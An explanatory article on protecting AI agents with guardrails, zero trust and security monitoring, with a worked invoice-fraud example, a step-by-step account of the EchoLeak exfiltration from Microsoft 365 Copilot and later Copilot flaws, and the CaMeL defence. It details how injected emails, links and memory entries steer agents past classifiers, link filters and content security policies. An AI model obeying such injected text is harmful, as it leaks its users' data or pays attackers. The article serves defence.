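# Combining AI guardrails with threat detection and zero trust security

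## What guardrails, threat detection and zero trust each do

Companies and public bodies have begun to hand routine office work to AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. The model itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do something, such as send an email or query a database, and the program around the model acts on the request. A mistake can do more harm when it leads to an action. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) mentions someone who tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a car for $1. A dealership can try to disown what its chatbot wrote, but it is harder to reverse a bank transfer that an agent has already made.

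Three sets of controls, developed separately, protect such systems. Guardrails check a model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions and can block, change or flag them. Threat detection and response collects records of activity, finds signs of attack in them, and contains and repairs the damage. Zero trust is a security design that decides each access request on evidence and never grants access merely because the request comes from inside the network. Security teams developed detection and zero trust for people, laptops and ordinary software. These guardrails arrived with language models, and whoever builds the AI product tends to manage them.

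### Guardrails

The simplest guardrails are rules that check a value against a list or a limit. For example, a rule might check a sender's address against a list of known suppliers, or a payment against a maximum. It gives the same answer every time, and anyone who reads it can work out what it will do. Rules work well for values with a fixed form but poorly for prose. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, David C warns developers to be wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways.

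A trained classifier handles reworded attacks better than a list of rules does. It is a model, usually a small one, that developers train on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each passage, and the guardrail blocks those that score above a threshold set by the operator. Because the score reflects overall resemblance to past attacks, the classifier can catch a phrasing that no rule lists. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate text, such as honest invoices. The classifier also usually scores a passage without any information about the agent's task. It may therefore fail to distinguish a supplier's real notice of new bank details from a fraudulent one with similar wording.

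A guardrail that uses a second language model can consider the most context. The operator gives this model the task, the organisation's policy and the first model's proposed action, and asks whether they are consistent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, recommends a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before execution. It recommends layering this check with rule-based filters, anomaly detection and machine-learning filters, and treats none of them as enough alone. The second model is slower than a rule and requires another model call each time. It also shares a weakness with the model it guards, because the text it reads may well include the attacker's.

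Where a guardrail sits matters about as much as its type. A guardrail on the input can check the whole email but not what the model will do next. A guardrail on the proposed action can check the recipient and the amount, but it can check the email only if the system passes it along. Every guardrail also needs a setting for when it doesn't respond because the service has crashed or the network is slow. It can fail open, which allows the action, or fail closed, which blocks it. The Australian Signals Directorate favours safe defaults, under which an agent stops in uncertain cases and refers them to a human reviewer. That is sensible for payments, but an operator whose agent answers thousands of trivial questions an hour might reasonably choose otherwise for some checks.

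### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

Prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, is the hardest attack for guardrails to handle. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, email or web page that the model reads, so the attacker doesn't need an account on the system. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may follow it.

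The general problem is old. As Schneier points out, mixing data with commands is at the root of many computer vulnerabilities, most famously SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases, and for years an attacker could type a fragment of SQL into a box on a web page and have the database run it. Parameterised queries fixed this by having the program send the command and the visitor's input separately. The database engine treats commands and values as different things, so as long as the programmer keeps them separate, it can never interpret the input as a command.

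A language model offers no such handle. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of tokens (fragments of words), and it predicts the next token. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a preprint survey, writes an agent's choice as a draw from a probability distribution:

aₜ ~ P(aₜ | Hₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁; θ)

Here aₜ is the agent's next action, H the history so far, o the latest observation and θ the model's learned parameters. An incoming email is part of o, so whoever wrote it has some influence over the probability of every action that follows. Nothing in the formula marks the email as information only. Because each action is sampled, the same email can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so resisting an attack once is weak evidence that a filter or model will resist it again.

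Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this failure instruction boundary collapse. Developers try to prevent it by training models to give the operator's instructions priority, marking outside text as data, and running detectors of the kind described above. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. This is a judgement based on how the models work, not a proof. Even if he is wrong, as long as some injections get through, the designer has to ask what an agent could do if one succeeds.

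### Zero trust

Access control settles that question without reading the email. The standard account of modern access control is *Zero Trust Architecture*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2020.

Older corporate networks put their effort into the perimeter. Firewalls kept strangers out, and anyone who had logged in could reach a broad collection of systems, so an attacker who got through once could move from machine to machine with little in the way. NIST advises organisations to assume that an attacker is already inside. Seven tenets follow, given here in shortened form:

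1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource that needs protection.
2. Traffic on the organisation's own network has to meet the same security requirements as traffic from anywhere else.
3. Access covers one session and carries the least privilege the task needs. Access to one resource does not bring access to another.
4. Policy is dynamic. It weighs the requester's identity, the state of the device, past behaviour, and circumstances such as the time of day or an attack in progress.
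5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices and software, and may refuse connections from anything it finds subverted or vulnerable.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and the system repeats them as circumstances change.
7. The organisation gathers as much information as it can about its assets, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve policy.

The third tenet includes least privilege, which means giving a user, program or agent only the access it needs for its current task. NIST presents the seven tenets as an ideal and accepts that an organisation may not fully implement all of them.

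Two components put zero trust principles into practice. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request for access, and the policy enforcement point, which sits between the requester and the resource, carries out that decision. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which orders the connection opened or closed. The enforcement point forwards each request to the policy engine, which evaluates it using what the organisation knows about the requester, the requesting machine, the resource's requirements and current threats. If the engine approves the request, the administrator tells the enforcement point to open a connection for that session. The administrator can later order the connection closed when the work is finished, time runs out or a security alert comes in.

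The engine may require a request to meet every condition on a list, or it may compute a confidence score from weighted inputs and compare it with a threshold for the resource. It may also evaluate each request alone or use the requester's recent history. NIST prefers using history where an organisation can manage it, and gives the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the count suddenly passes 100, each request still looks proper on its own, so only an engine that tracks earlier requests has grounds for an alert.

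A zero trust checkpoint can't apply policy beyond its own location. NIST compares this to an airport, where passengers clear one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area then counts as trusted. NIST therefore wants enforcement points as close to each resource as possible. Zero trust also tends to fail closed. Because nothing connects without approval, an organisation's work can stop if the decision point becomes unreachable.

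### The confused deputy

Zero trust determines whether a requester may access a particular resource at a given moment. It mostly does not evaluate the requester's reasons. NIST acknowledges that an attacker with a real personnel officer's credentials and company computer may still be able to open the employee database, because the officer's account has permission to do so.

With an agent, the attacker doesn't need to steal the credentials. Security engineers use the term confused deputy for a trusted program that is tricked into using its access for someone who lacks it. An agent that reads outside text and holds valid credentials closely fits that description. The supplier register and the finance system both accept the agent's credentials, even though the instruction to misuse the two systems came from a stranger's email. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because,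 in his view, engineers can repair an ordinary program of this kind but cannot fully repair the model. In 2020, two years before anyone coined the term prompt injection, NIST's document warned of one form of this risk, in which an attacker tricks a software agent that helps manage security into granting the attacker greater access.

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) likewise says that traditional access controls will not keep agents in general from misusing permissions they legitimately hold. Anthropic is a vendor promoting its own framework, but the claim agrees with what NIST had already said about people.

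Access control can reduce the permissions that an attacker might use. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule hinders a lot of useful work. For example, a stranger may send a company an invoice but may not order a payment, so an agent that has just read the invoice may not order one either. Something other than the model, such as a clerk or a fixed check in ordinary code, then has to authorize the payment. For this reason, some research systems now test each tool call against a policy outside the model.

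### Detection and response

Filters and permissions don't stop every attack, so someone has to notice the ones that get through. In a large organisation, a team called the security operations centre (SOC) watches for attacks and responds to them. Its main tool is a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs from many sources and raises alerts.

Applications, enforcement points and guardrails log what happens. The SIEM collects these logs and compares them with known signs of attack or with normal activity. When the SIEM raises an alert, an analyst decides whether it is real and how far the problem extends, contains it, and repairs what the attacker changed. The lessons are then used to update the detection rules.

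NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, whose second version Pascoe, Quinn and Scarfone (2024), in *The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0*, set out, gives this cycle a place among an organisation's other security duties. NIST divides the framework into six functions:

- **Govern** covers strategy, policy, and who answers for what. For an agent, that includes naming the person responsible for its payments.
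- **Identify** covers knowing what systems the organisation has and what could go wrong with them.
- **Protect** covers safeguards such as identity management and access control. Zero trust belongs mainly here, and guardrails fit here most naturally too.
- **Detect** covers continuous monitoring and the analysis of suspicious events.
- **Respond** covers managing, analysing, reporting and containing an incident.
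- **Recover** covers restoring normal work and telling people about it.

NIST describes the six functions as concurrent and continuous, although their order suggests a sequence, and NIST (2025) gives all six a role in incident response. The framework specifies outcomes, and each organisation chooses how to achieve them. For instance, it does not specify which guardrail to buy, although NIST has since drafted a profile that applies the six functions to AI.

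Agents make detection harder. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that long chains of model reasoning produce very large and often repetitive logs, and that an agent can act faster than people can watch it. It also describes a hypothetical procurement agent with excessive access, which an attacker uses to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every logged action. A record of who did what is therefore not enough. David C suggests logging the model's full input and output where possible, along with its tool use. He also suggests paying attention to failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts before one works.

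### An accounts-payable agent, step by step

Suppose a company has an agent that handles suppliers' invoices. It has three tools, which let it read the invoice mailbox, look up a supplier in the supplier register, and submit a payment request to the finance system. It cannot edit the register, and a clerk must approve any payment above £5,000. The agent has an identity separate from any employee's, and its credentials expire when each job ends.

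The company receives an invoice by email for £4,200 from a supplier it has used for years. It doesn't know that a criminal controls the supplier's mailbox. The attachment contains instructions for the model to send the payment to a different bank account.

Guardrails inspect the text first. A rule checks the sender's address against the list of suppliers and correctly finds a match. A classifier then reads the message and the attachment and scores them just below the blocking threshold. The score is logged, and the email goes through to the model.

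Next, the model writes a tool call to look up the supplier. The enforcement point in front of the register holds the call and requests authorization from the decision point, which has access to the agent's identity, current task and recent activity. The decision point grants read access to this one supplier's record for this session. The model now has two account numbers in its context, one from the register and one from the attachment, and the injected text makes it more likely to use the wrong one.

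The model then proposes a payment of £4,200 to the account given in the attachment. If the access policy covers only the agent, the tool and the amount, the request goes through without a clerk's review, because the agent may submit payments and £4,200 is under the limit. A guardrail on the proposed action can catch the problem with a simple rule that compares the account number in the tool call with the one in the register. The numbers differ, so the guardrail blocks the call. This doesn't require a second model or a classifier to understand the email, but someone must have thought of the rule in advance.

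By this point the log holds the email, the model's output, the classifier's score, both tool calls, the access decisions and the blocked payment. The agent has no permission to write to the log store, so an attacker who steers the agent cannot use it to alter or delete these records. A near-threshold score means little on its own, and a blocked payment may only mean that an honest supplier mistyped an account number. The SIEM raises an alert because it has a rule that matches when both occur within one task.

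An analyst in the SOC reads the entries and decides to cut the agent off. The policy administrator ends the agent's open sessions, and the enforcement points refuse its next calls to the register and the finance system. The analyst also cancels the agent's credentials. This matters if they are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, because someone else could keep using a copy after the agent is stopped. Meanwhile, an egress control, which limits where a system can send data or open connections, has kept the agent's machine from contacting anything beyond the three systems it needs. In the slower work that follows, the finance team holds the agent's pending payments and reviews recent ones, and someone calls the supplier on a number already on file. The agent returns to work once its owner is satisfied that the checks would catch the same trick again.

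If the criminal's account number had got into the register two days earlier by some other route, the email would need no hidden text, because an ordinary invoice would do. The guardrail would find matching numbers, the decision point would find an authorised agent with a permitted request, and the log would show a routine payment to a registered supplier. The remaining clue would be that somebody changed the supplier's bank details shortly before the payment. Different systems record these two events, so the company would connect them in time only if the SIEM received both and someone had written a rule that joins them.

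| Control | What it sees | What it can stop | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Text that the model reads and writes; tool calls that it proposes | Injected text that they recognise; actions that break a rule | Activity that bypasses the model, such as a thief using the agent's token directly |
| Zero trust | The identity, permissions, device and circumstances behind each request | Access beyond the task; movement into other systems | Why an authorised agent made a permitted request |
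| Threat detection and response | Logs from many systems, over time | The spread of an attack once signs of it appear | Anything that no system logs; the misuse in actions that look routine |

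## EchoLeak: an email that got past Microsoft 365 Copilot's filters

The invoice example relied on a later check to catch what the classifier had missed. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the later checks failed too. Aim Labs called it EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker only had to email an employee. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question from the employee, confidential text could reach the attacker's server without anyone clicking on anything.

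Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, a search component finds material that seems relevant and adds it to the model's context alongside the question. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, Teams chats and the company's internal SharePoint sites. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could email an employee, so strangers could get text into the model's context.

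The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the files and messages retrieved for the question, the earlier conversation, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. It couldn't take the whole mailbox at once, but the email could direct the model to pick out the most sensitive item available. Aim Labs also showed that one email could turn up in Copilot's answers on a range of unrelated subjects, so the attacker didn't have to guess what the employee would ask.

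### Dates, severity and harm

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, compiles a timeline from public sources. Microsoft began repairs by April 2025, finished them in May, and published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs made its research public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the same months for the report and the fix. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a vulnerability database entry, lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service. Microsoft could therefore repair the flaw on its own servers, and customers had nothing to install.

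EchoLeak has two published severity scores. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 9.3 out of 10 (critical). Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists 7.5 (high), apparently from the US National Vulnerability Database. The lower score is based on the assumption that the damage stays within the vulnerable component. That is a strange assumption for an assistant designed to read from other systems, so the higher score seems more accurate.

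Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, according to Ravia and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Aim Labs also knew of no victims. Microsoft's assurance depends heavily on its own records, since it ran the service, and a customer would have had trouble checking it.

### Four defences and what each assumed

Microsoft's first defence was a classifier meant to catch injected instructions in incoming content before they reached the model. Microsoft calls such an injection a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). The classifier relied on hostile text looking different from ordinary mail, but office workers email each other all day asking for files and summaries, and Aim Labs' email read like one of those requests. Ravia adds that developers have few training examples because good collections of real-world injections are scarce. He thinks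 detecting such an email is inherently difficult, though not impossible.

Other defences have done no better against people who set out to beat them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get harmful output from a model). They bypassed most of the defences over 90% of the time, although attacks had succeeded at rates near zero in most of the original evaluations. A vendor's test results from a fixed set of old attacks are therefore weak evidence of how well a product will withstand an attacker who can study it and try again.

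Injected instructions are of limited use to an attacker who can't get the data out. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so Aim Labs looked at links. A web address can contain data, and the server that receives the request records the address. Microsoft's second defence removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the user could click on them. But Markdown, the formatting language of Copilot's answers, has several notations for a link, and the filter missed some that the display software would still turn into working links.

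A user has to click a link, but the browser fetches an image as soon as the answer appears. Microsoft applied the same filter to images, with the same gap. Automatic loading relies on the assumption that whoever wrote the page chose the images, but here the model wrote part of the page under the influence of a stranger's email. Just displaying the answer could send a request whose address contained company data.

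The last barrier was a content security policy, which is a list of the domains from which a web page may load content. This form of egress control worked at first, and the browser refused to contact Aim Labs' server because it was not on the list. However, the policy checked only the domain that the browser contacted directly, and some services on permitted Microsoft domains fetch other web addresses on a visitor's behalf. Aim Labs searched the list and found two such services, one in SharePoint and one in Teams. The SharePoint service worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but the Teams service had no such condition. It contacted the outside server from Microsoft's machines, where the browser's policy does not apply.

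The Teams service was a confused deputy of the ordinary kind, which can be fixed. Under the list, requests also counted as safe because of the network they went to, a mistake that zero trust is supposed to correct. The list was broad too, with nearly 30 distinct entries in the version Ravia prints, 11 of which cover every subdomain of a site.

Copilot normally names the documents it used for an answer, which might have revealed the email, but the email's instructions could also suppress those references. At most, the employee would have noticed a broken image.

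Counting the layers overstates how safe the product was. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of hostile emails and the link filter misses 5% of hostile links. If the misses were independent, only 1 attack in 400 would pass both. But attackers who know a gap in each filter can write every email to fit both, which leaves only the model's output to chance. The layers did make the attack harder, because Aim Labs had to find a separate gap in each, and Ravia describes the search through Microsoft's services as tedious. That work would deter a casual attacker more than a patient one.

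### Would a different design have stopped it?

Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that a precise name helps engineers build a precise defence, as happened when they distinguished stack overflows (one way of corrupting a program's memory) from buffer overflows in general. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a blog post named after Ravia's article, Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs its own term. He had already seen similar thefts in a dozen products. Aim Labs had a commercial interest in the term because it had developed a guardrail against scope violations. Still, a detector that looks for untrusted text making the model use trusted data has a more definite target than one trained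 on suspicious phrasing in general.

Willison's own account is more useful for testing alternatives. He expects this sort of theft wherever a system combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. EchoLeak needed all three, so in principle Microsoft could have stopped it by removing any one.

Software can separate trusted from untrusted content in a weak or a strong way. The weak way is to label outside text and tell the model never to obey it. Reddy and Gujral recommend this, but it works only if the model follows that instruction, and David C's argument about instructions and data gives little reason to count on that. The strong way is for the search component to exclude outside email from any answer about internal matters. Reddy and Gujral say that EchoLeak then "fails by design", which seems right because the hostile email and the confidential files are never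 in the same context.

The strong form would make Copilot much less useful, though. An employee might ask whether a supplier's latest quote fits the project budget, and the answer needs one outside email and one internal file. Reddy and Gujral would allow outside content when the user explicitly asks for it. Copilot could then answer the question, but the danger would return for that question. Summarising one outside email on its own is safer if the software also clears the earlier conversation, which Ravia lists among the things that could leak. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options to keep outside communications out of Copilot's answers in certain contexts, and they accept that Copilot may then miss relevant information. Some research systems track where each piece of data came from and enforce rules on its use, which might allow a less drastic separation.

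A stricter egress control would probably have stopped the theft with much less effort. Microsoft already had a list of permitted domains, but it could have removed the entries that covered whole families of sites, along with any domain hosting a service that fetches addresses supplied by strangers. Reddy and Gujral also suggest a signed media proxy, a go-between that loads only images whose addresses carry a valid, unexpired signature. If Microsoft's own software did the signing and never signed addresses composed by the model, an address the model wrote under an attacker's influence would fail the check. A blunter option was for Copilot to show no images in answers that drew on outside email.

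Users would lose some pictures and previews, and Microsoft's engineers would have to review the list of permitted domains whenever another team added a feature to one of them. These drawbacks seem minor for an assistant that answers mostly in text.

Egress control is a good second layer behind a classifier because it checks where data is going rather than how an email is worded. An attacker can reword an email as often as he likes, but stolen data is useless to him unless it reaches a place he can read. The egress control in EchoLeak had a gap, of a kind that engineers can find and close. Egress control only protects against data theft, however. An injected email could still make Copilot give the employee false figures or a fraudulent account number, which could do damage without any data leaving the company.

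Narrower data access would have reduced the loss but not prevented it. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, and many employees can open far more than their work requires. If a company kept salary files and acquisition plans out of Copilot's search, an attacker couldn't obtain them this way but could still take whatever remained. Each exclusion also removes answers that someone wanted, since people buy such an assistant largely to search everything at once.

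Reddy and Gujral also propose asking the user before Copilot contacts an outside site. That would have helped against a plain link to an unknown server, but in the final version of EchoLeak the visible destination was a Microsoft domain, which would probably have reassured users.

All of these judgements rest on reasoning rather than experiments. Reddy and Gujral match countermeasures to the steps of the attack in a table. They describe its ticks in one sentence as coverage "in our tests", but say in their limitations section that they neither reproduced the attack nor ran any experiments. In the table, they expect a strict content security policy to stop the theft but don't expect labelling outside text to do so. This agrees with the argument here but isn't independent evidence for it.

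### What a SOC could have seen

Most of the attack would have looked like office work. The mail system would have recorded a text message with no malware attached. Copilot would have read files the employee was allowed to open, in reply to a question the employee had asked. The browser would then have fetched an image from a Microsoft domain. Reddy and Gujral write that the final request could reach the attacker from Microsoft's servers or from the victim's address. If it came from Microsoft's servers, the employer's network equipment would not have recorded a connection to the attacker.

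Alerts from the guardrail wouldn't have helped. Microsoft's security products can turn guardrail events into alerts, but a classifier that mistakes a hostile email for a harmless one doesn't generate an event.

To find the attack, an analyst would have needed a record of the documents used in each answer, where they came from, and the full URL of every request the answer triggered. A SIEM rule could then look for an answer that mixed outside email with internal files and led to a request containing a long, random-looking string. Reddy and Gujral recommend logging prompts, sources and outgoing requests, while protecting employees' privacy. Copilot normally mixes outside and internal material, so the rule's first condition would match constantly, and detection would depend mostly on spotting the string in the request.

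Even a good rule would have fired too late to save the data, which left as soon as the answer appeared, but it would have helped the investigation. A SOC with those logs could find the email, delete copies from other mailboxes and work out what data had been taken. Once Microsoft announced the flaw, the SOC could also search past months of logs instead of taking the company's word that nothing had happened. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting would have blocked the attack.

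### The Copilot flaws of 2026

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but researchers kept finding similar flaws. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a Copilot flaw from October 2025 that could also disclose information without any user action and has the same score as EchoLeak, 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists another from March 2026, scored at 7.1, that required some user action. Neither entry reports exploitation or explains much about the cause. Varonis, which sells data-security software, published fuller accounts of three Copilot flaws in 2026.

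The first affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version, but not Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) explains that the victim had to click one genuine Microsoft link. Copilot treated text inside the link as though the user had typed it, so the attacker didn't need to get an email into the search results or wait for a question. Microsoft had a safeguard against sending personal data to outside sites, but it checked only the first web request in a task. Varonis guesses that Microsoft did this for speed. EchoLeak's classifier checked the email and misjudged it, whereas in Reprompt the safeguard worked but wasn't running when the data left.

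Reprompt also made detection harder. After the first click, the attacker's server sent further instructions, which could depend on what Copilot had already revealed. A tool on the victim's computer that inspected the opening prompt would have found no sign of what the attacker would take. The theft could continue after the victim closed the chat.

The second flaw, SearchLeak, was again in the business product. Microsoft assigned it a CVE number on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical, according to The Next Web. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes another attack that began with one click on a Microsoft link. Copilot's search page followed instructions in the link and searched the victim's mailbox, calendar and files with the victim's full permissions. The demonstration stole the subject line of an email, and subject lines often contain login codes.

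Microsoft's output filter could neutralise the dangerous part of an answer, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer piece by piece and requested an image before the filter started. A guardrail that checks only the finished text can therefore return a clean result after the data has already leaked. Taler advises cleaning the output at the moment of display.

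The attack got data out through Bing, which the content security policy permitted. A Bing service would fetch a URL supplied by an attacker, as a Teams service had in EchoLeak. Bing was already on the list of permitted domains that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft may have had reasons to leave it there, but a review of every listed domain for such services could have found the route a year earlier. Taler now recommends that security teams do this review. He also suggests that they watch for Copilot search links containing encoded instructions, which are one of the few early signs available to a SOC in any of these cases.

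Varonis announced the third flaw in August. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a one-click attack on Copilot Personal that could read services the user had connected, such as Gmail and Google Drive. The United Nations University gives its severity as 8.8. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the fixes on 18 August 2026. The repair took about eight months, roughly twice as long as EchoLeak's. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. In the attack, Copilot itself would send the stolen data out through its normal web-fetching feature, and Varonis says network tools could not have told the request from a legitimate one.

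CoSnitch also makes cleanup harder. Copilot Personal keeps a memory across conversations, and a hostile web page could plant instructions there when a user asked for a summary of the page. The usual response to a compromised account is to change the password, end all sessions and perhaps re-enrol the device. According to Varonis, the planted instructions survive all these steps and stay active until the user deletes them in the memory settings.

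## CaMeL and AgentGuard: checking each action outside the model

Microsoft's defences against EchoLeak mostly checked text. Several research systems check the agent's actions instead. They treat each tool call as an untrusted proposal, and separate software decides whether to allow it. That software is a policy decision point. Besides the requester's identity and permissions, it can check what the user asked for and where the values in the call came from, information missing in a confused deputy attack.

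### How CaMeL keeps strangers out of the plan

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 design, which uses two language models so that the one controlling the tools never reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, describes how the two models divide the work. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and documents but has no tools.

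Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the plan. When the plan needs something from an email, such as a client's address, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as a variable. The privileged model never receives the answer. Injected text can corrupt the quarantined model's answer, but it can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model finished the plan before the quarantined model read the email.

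That protects the order of the actions but not their contents. Suppose the plan is to find Bob's address in some messages and send him the agenda. An injection can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the agenda then goes to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed.

CaMeL therefore attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. One label records the value's sources and another records who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values were used to produce others, so a sentence built partly from a stranger's email is still treated as coming partly from the stranger.

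Policies use these labels just before a tool runs. Each policy is a small Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce one for changing a bank password, which allows the change only if the new password came from a trusted source. The decision doesn't depend on how an email is worded, so rewording the email doesn't help the attacker. Policies can also use reader labels to protect confidentiality, for example by stopping the agent from sending a private calendar entry to someone who wasn't invited to the event.

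Stopping EchoLeak required something like a check on who may read the data, since the attacker's server had no right to receive company files. But CaMeL checks tool calls, and EchoLeak sent the data out through an image in the answer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output as one of three gaps in the design. An organisation could close this gap by treating the display of an answer as an action with its own policy.

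The same paper lists trust in the user's first prompt as another gap. If the software around CaMeL treated outside text as the user's request, as Copilot did in the Reprompt attack, the privileged model would write a plan for the attacker's task.

### An invoice, a plan and a payment policy

Suppose the accounts-payable agent runs on CaMeL, and its instruction is to pay new invoices from registered suppliers. The privileged model might write this plan:

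```
invoice = read_next_invoice()
details = extract(invoice, [supplier, account, amount, number])
record  = look_up_supplier(details.supplier)
submit_payment(record.account, details.amount, details.number)
```

The second line calls the quarantined model, and CaMeL labels everything in `details` as coming from an email. In the attachment, the criminal asks for payment to a new bank account. The quarantined model may well return that account number, but the last line uses the one from the supplier register instead.

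The privileged model might be less careful, though. A plan that paid `details.account` would look reasonable, since most invoices show the right account number. The company therefore adds a policy, with "ask a clerk" as a third possible answer:

```
before submit_payment(account, amount, number):
    if account was not read from the supplier register:   deny
    if number is in the list of paid invoices:            deny
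    if amount > £5,000:                                   ask a clerk
    otherwise:                                            allow
```

Under the careless plan, the account number carries the email label, so the first rule stops the payment. The rule also stops the payment when a supplier really has changed banks. That is the right result, because someone in finance should call the supplier and update the register before any money moves.

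The agent searched the register using a supplier name from the email, so if the labels are applied strictly, even the registered account number depends on the email. A policy that refused all such values would refuse every invoice. The policy here checks only where the agent read the account number. A stranger can therefore influence which registered supplier gets paid, but can't supply a new account.

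The amount raises the same problem. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example rule that lets an agent send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount depends on untrusted data. That works when a user types "send Anna £50", but it would stop an invoice agent from paying anyone, because the amount always comes from the invoice. The company's policy therefore has to accept an amount from an email, and it does so up to £5,000.

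A dishonest registered supplier can take advantage of this by sending an invoice for £4,800 for work it never did. The account number comes from the register, the invoice number is new, and the amount is under the limit, so every check works as written and the agent pays. The company could also require a matching purchase order and delivery record, but someone has to keep those records accurate, and an employee who signs a false delivery note defeats the check. A clerk could fall for the same fraud, but might also remember that nobody had seen the supplier's staff on site.

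The system must also make sure that the action it carries out is the one it approved. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) shows how to do this, using the example of an agent that sends an invoice to an approver. A trusted gateway writes the recipient, the channel, the invoice version and other details in a fixed form, then computes a keyed digest, a short code that changes if any of these details change. The policy engine approves only that digest. Just before sending, a separate executor computes the digest again and refuses to send the invoice if the two differ. The agent can't bypass the executor, because only the executor can reach the email service.

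### What CaMeL does to task completion

Most of these systems' designers test them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated Slack, banking, travel and office workspace settings. Its attacks are instructions planted in data that the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Other groups later measured weaker task performance.

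Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their extension on all 97 tasks without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Their results, added up, show that CaMeL completed 49 tasks. Another 22 failed under both systems because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, a problem that a stronger planning model would probably reduce. Both systems blocked 17 harmless plans. Only the extension completed the remaining 9 tasks, mostly because CaMeL had blocked the plan over something it could check only at runtime, such as who could read a file.

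CaMeL's policies therefore stopped somewhere between 17 and 26 of the 97 harmless tasks, which is a lot for an office to put up with. The test didn't include an undefended agent, so we can't tell how many of the 22 failures the model would have had without CaMeL. CaMeL completed 28 of 40 workspace tasks but only 6 of 21 Slack tasks, perhaps because more of the Slack tasks involve acting on what other people wrote.

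Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policies halved its task completion in the banking setting. They also built their own agent, which tracks data similarly and always keeps enforcement on. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. This suggests that tracking where data came from doesn't have to reduce task completion so much. But the banking setting has only 16 tasks, and the researchers were evaluating their own agent.

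CaMeL also takes work to set up. Its privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that standard tool descriptions often omit the output format, and that adding it was necessary for reasonable task completion. The paper calls this a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for a company with a few stable internal tools, but less so for one whose tools change every week.

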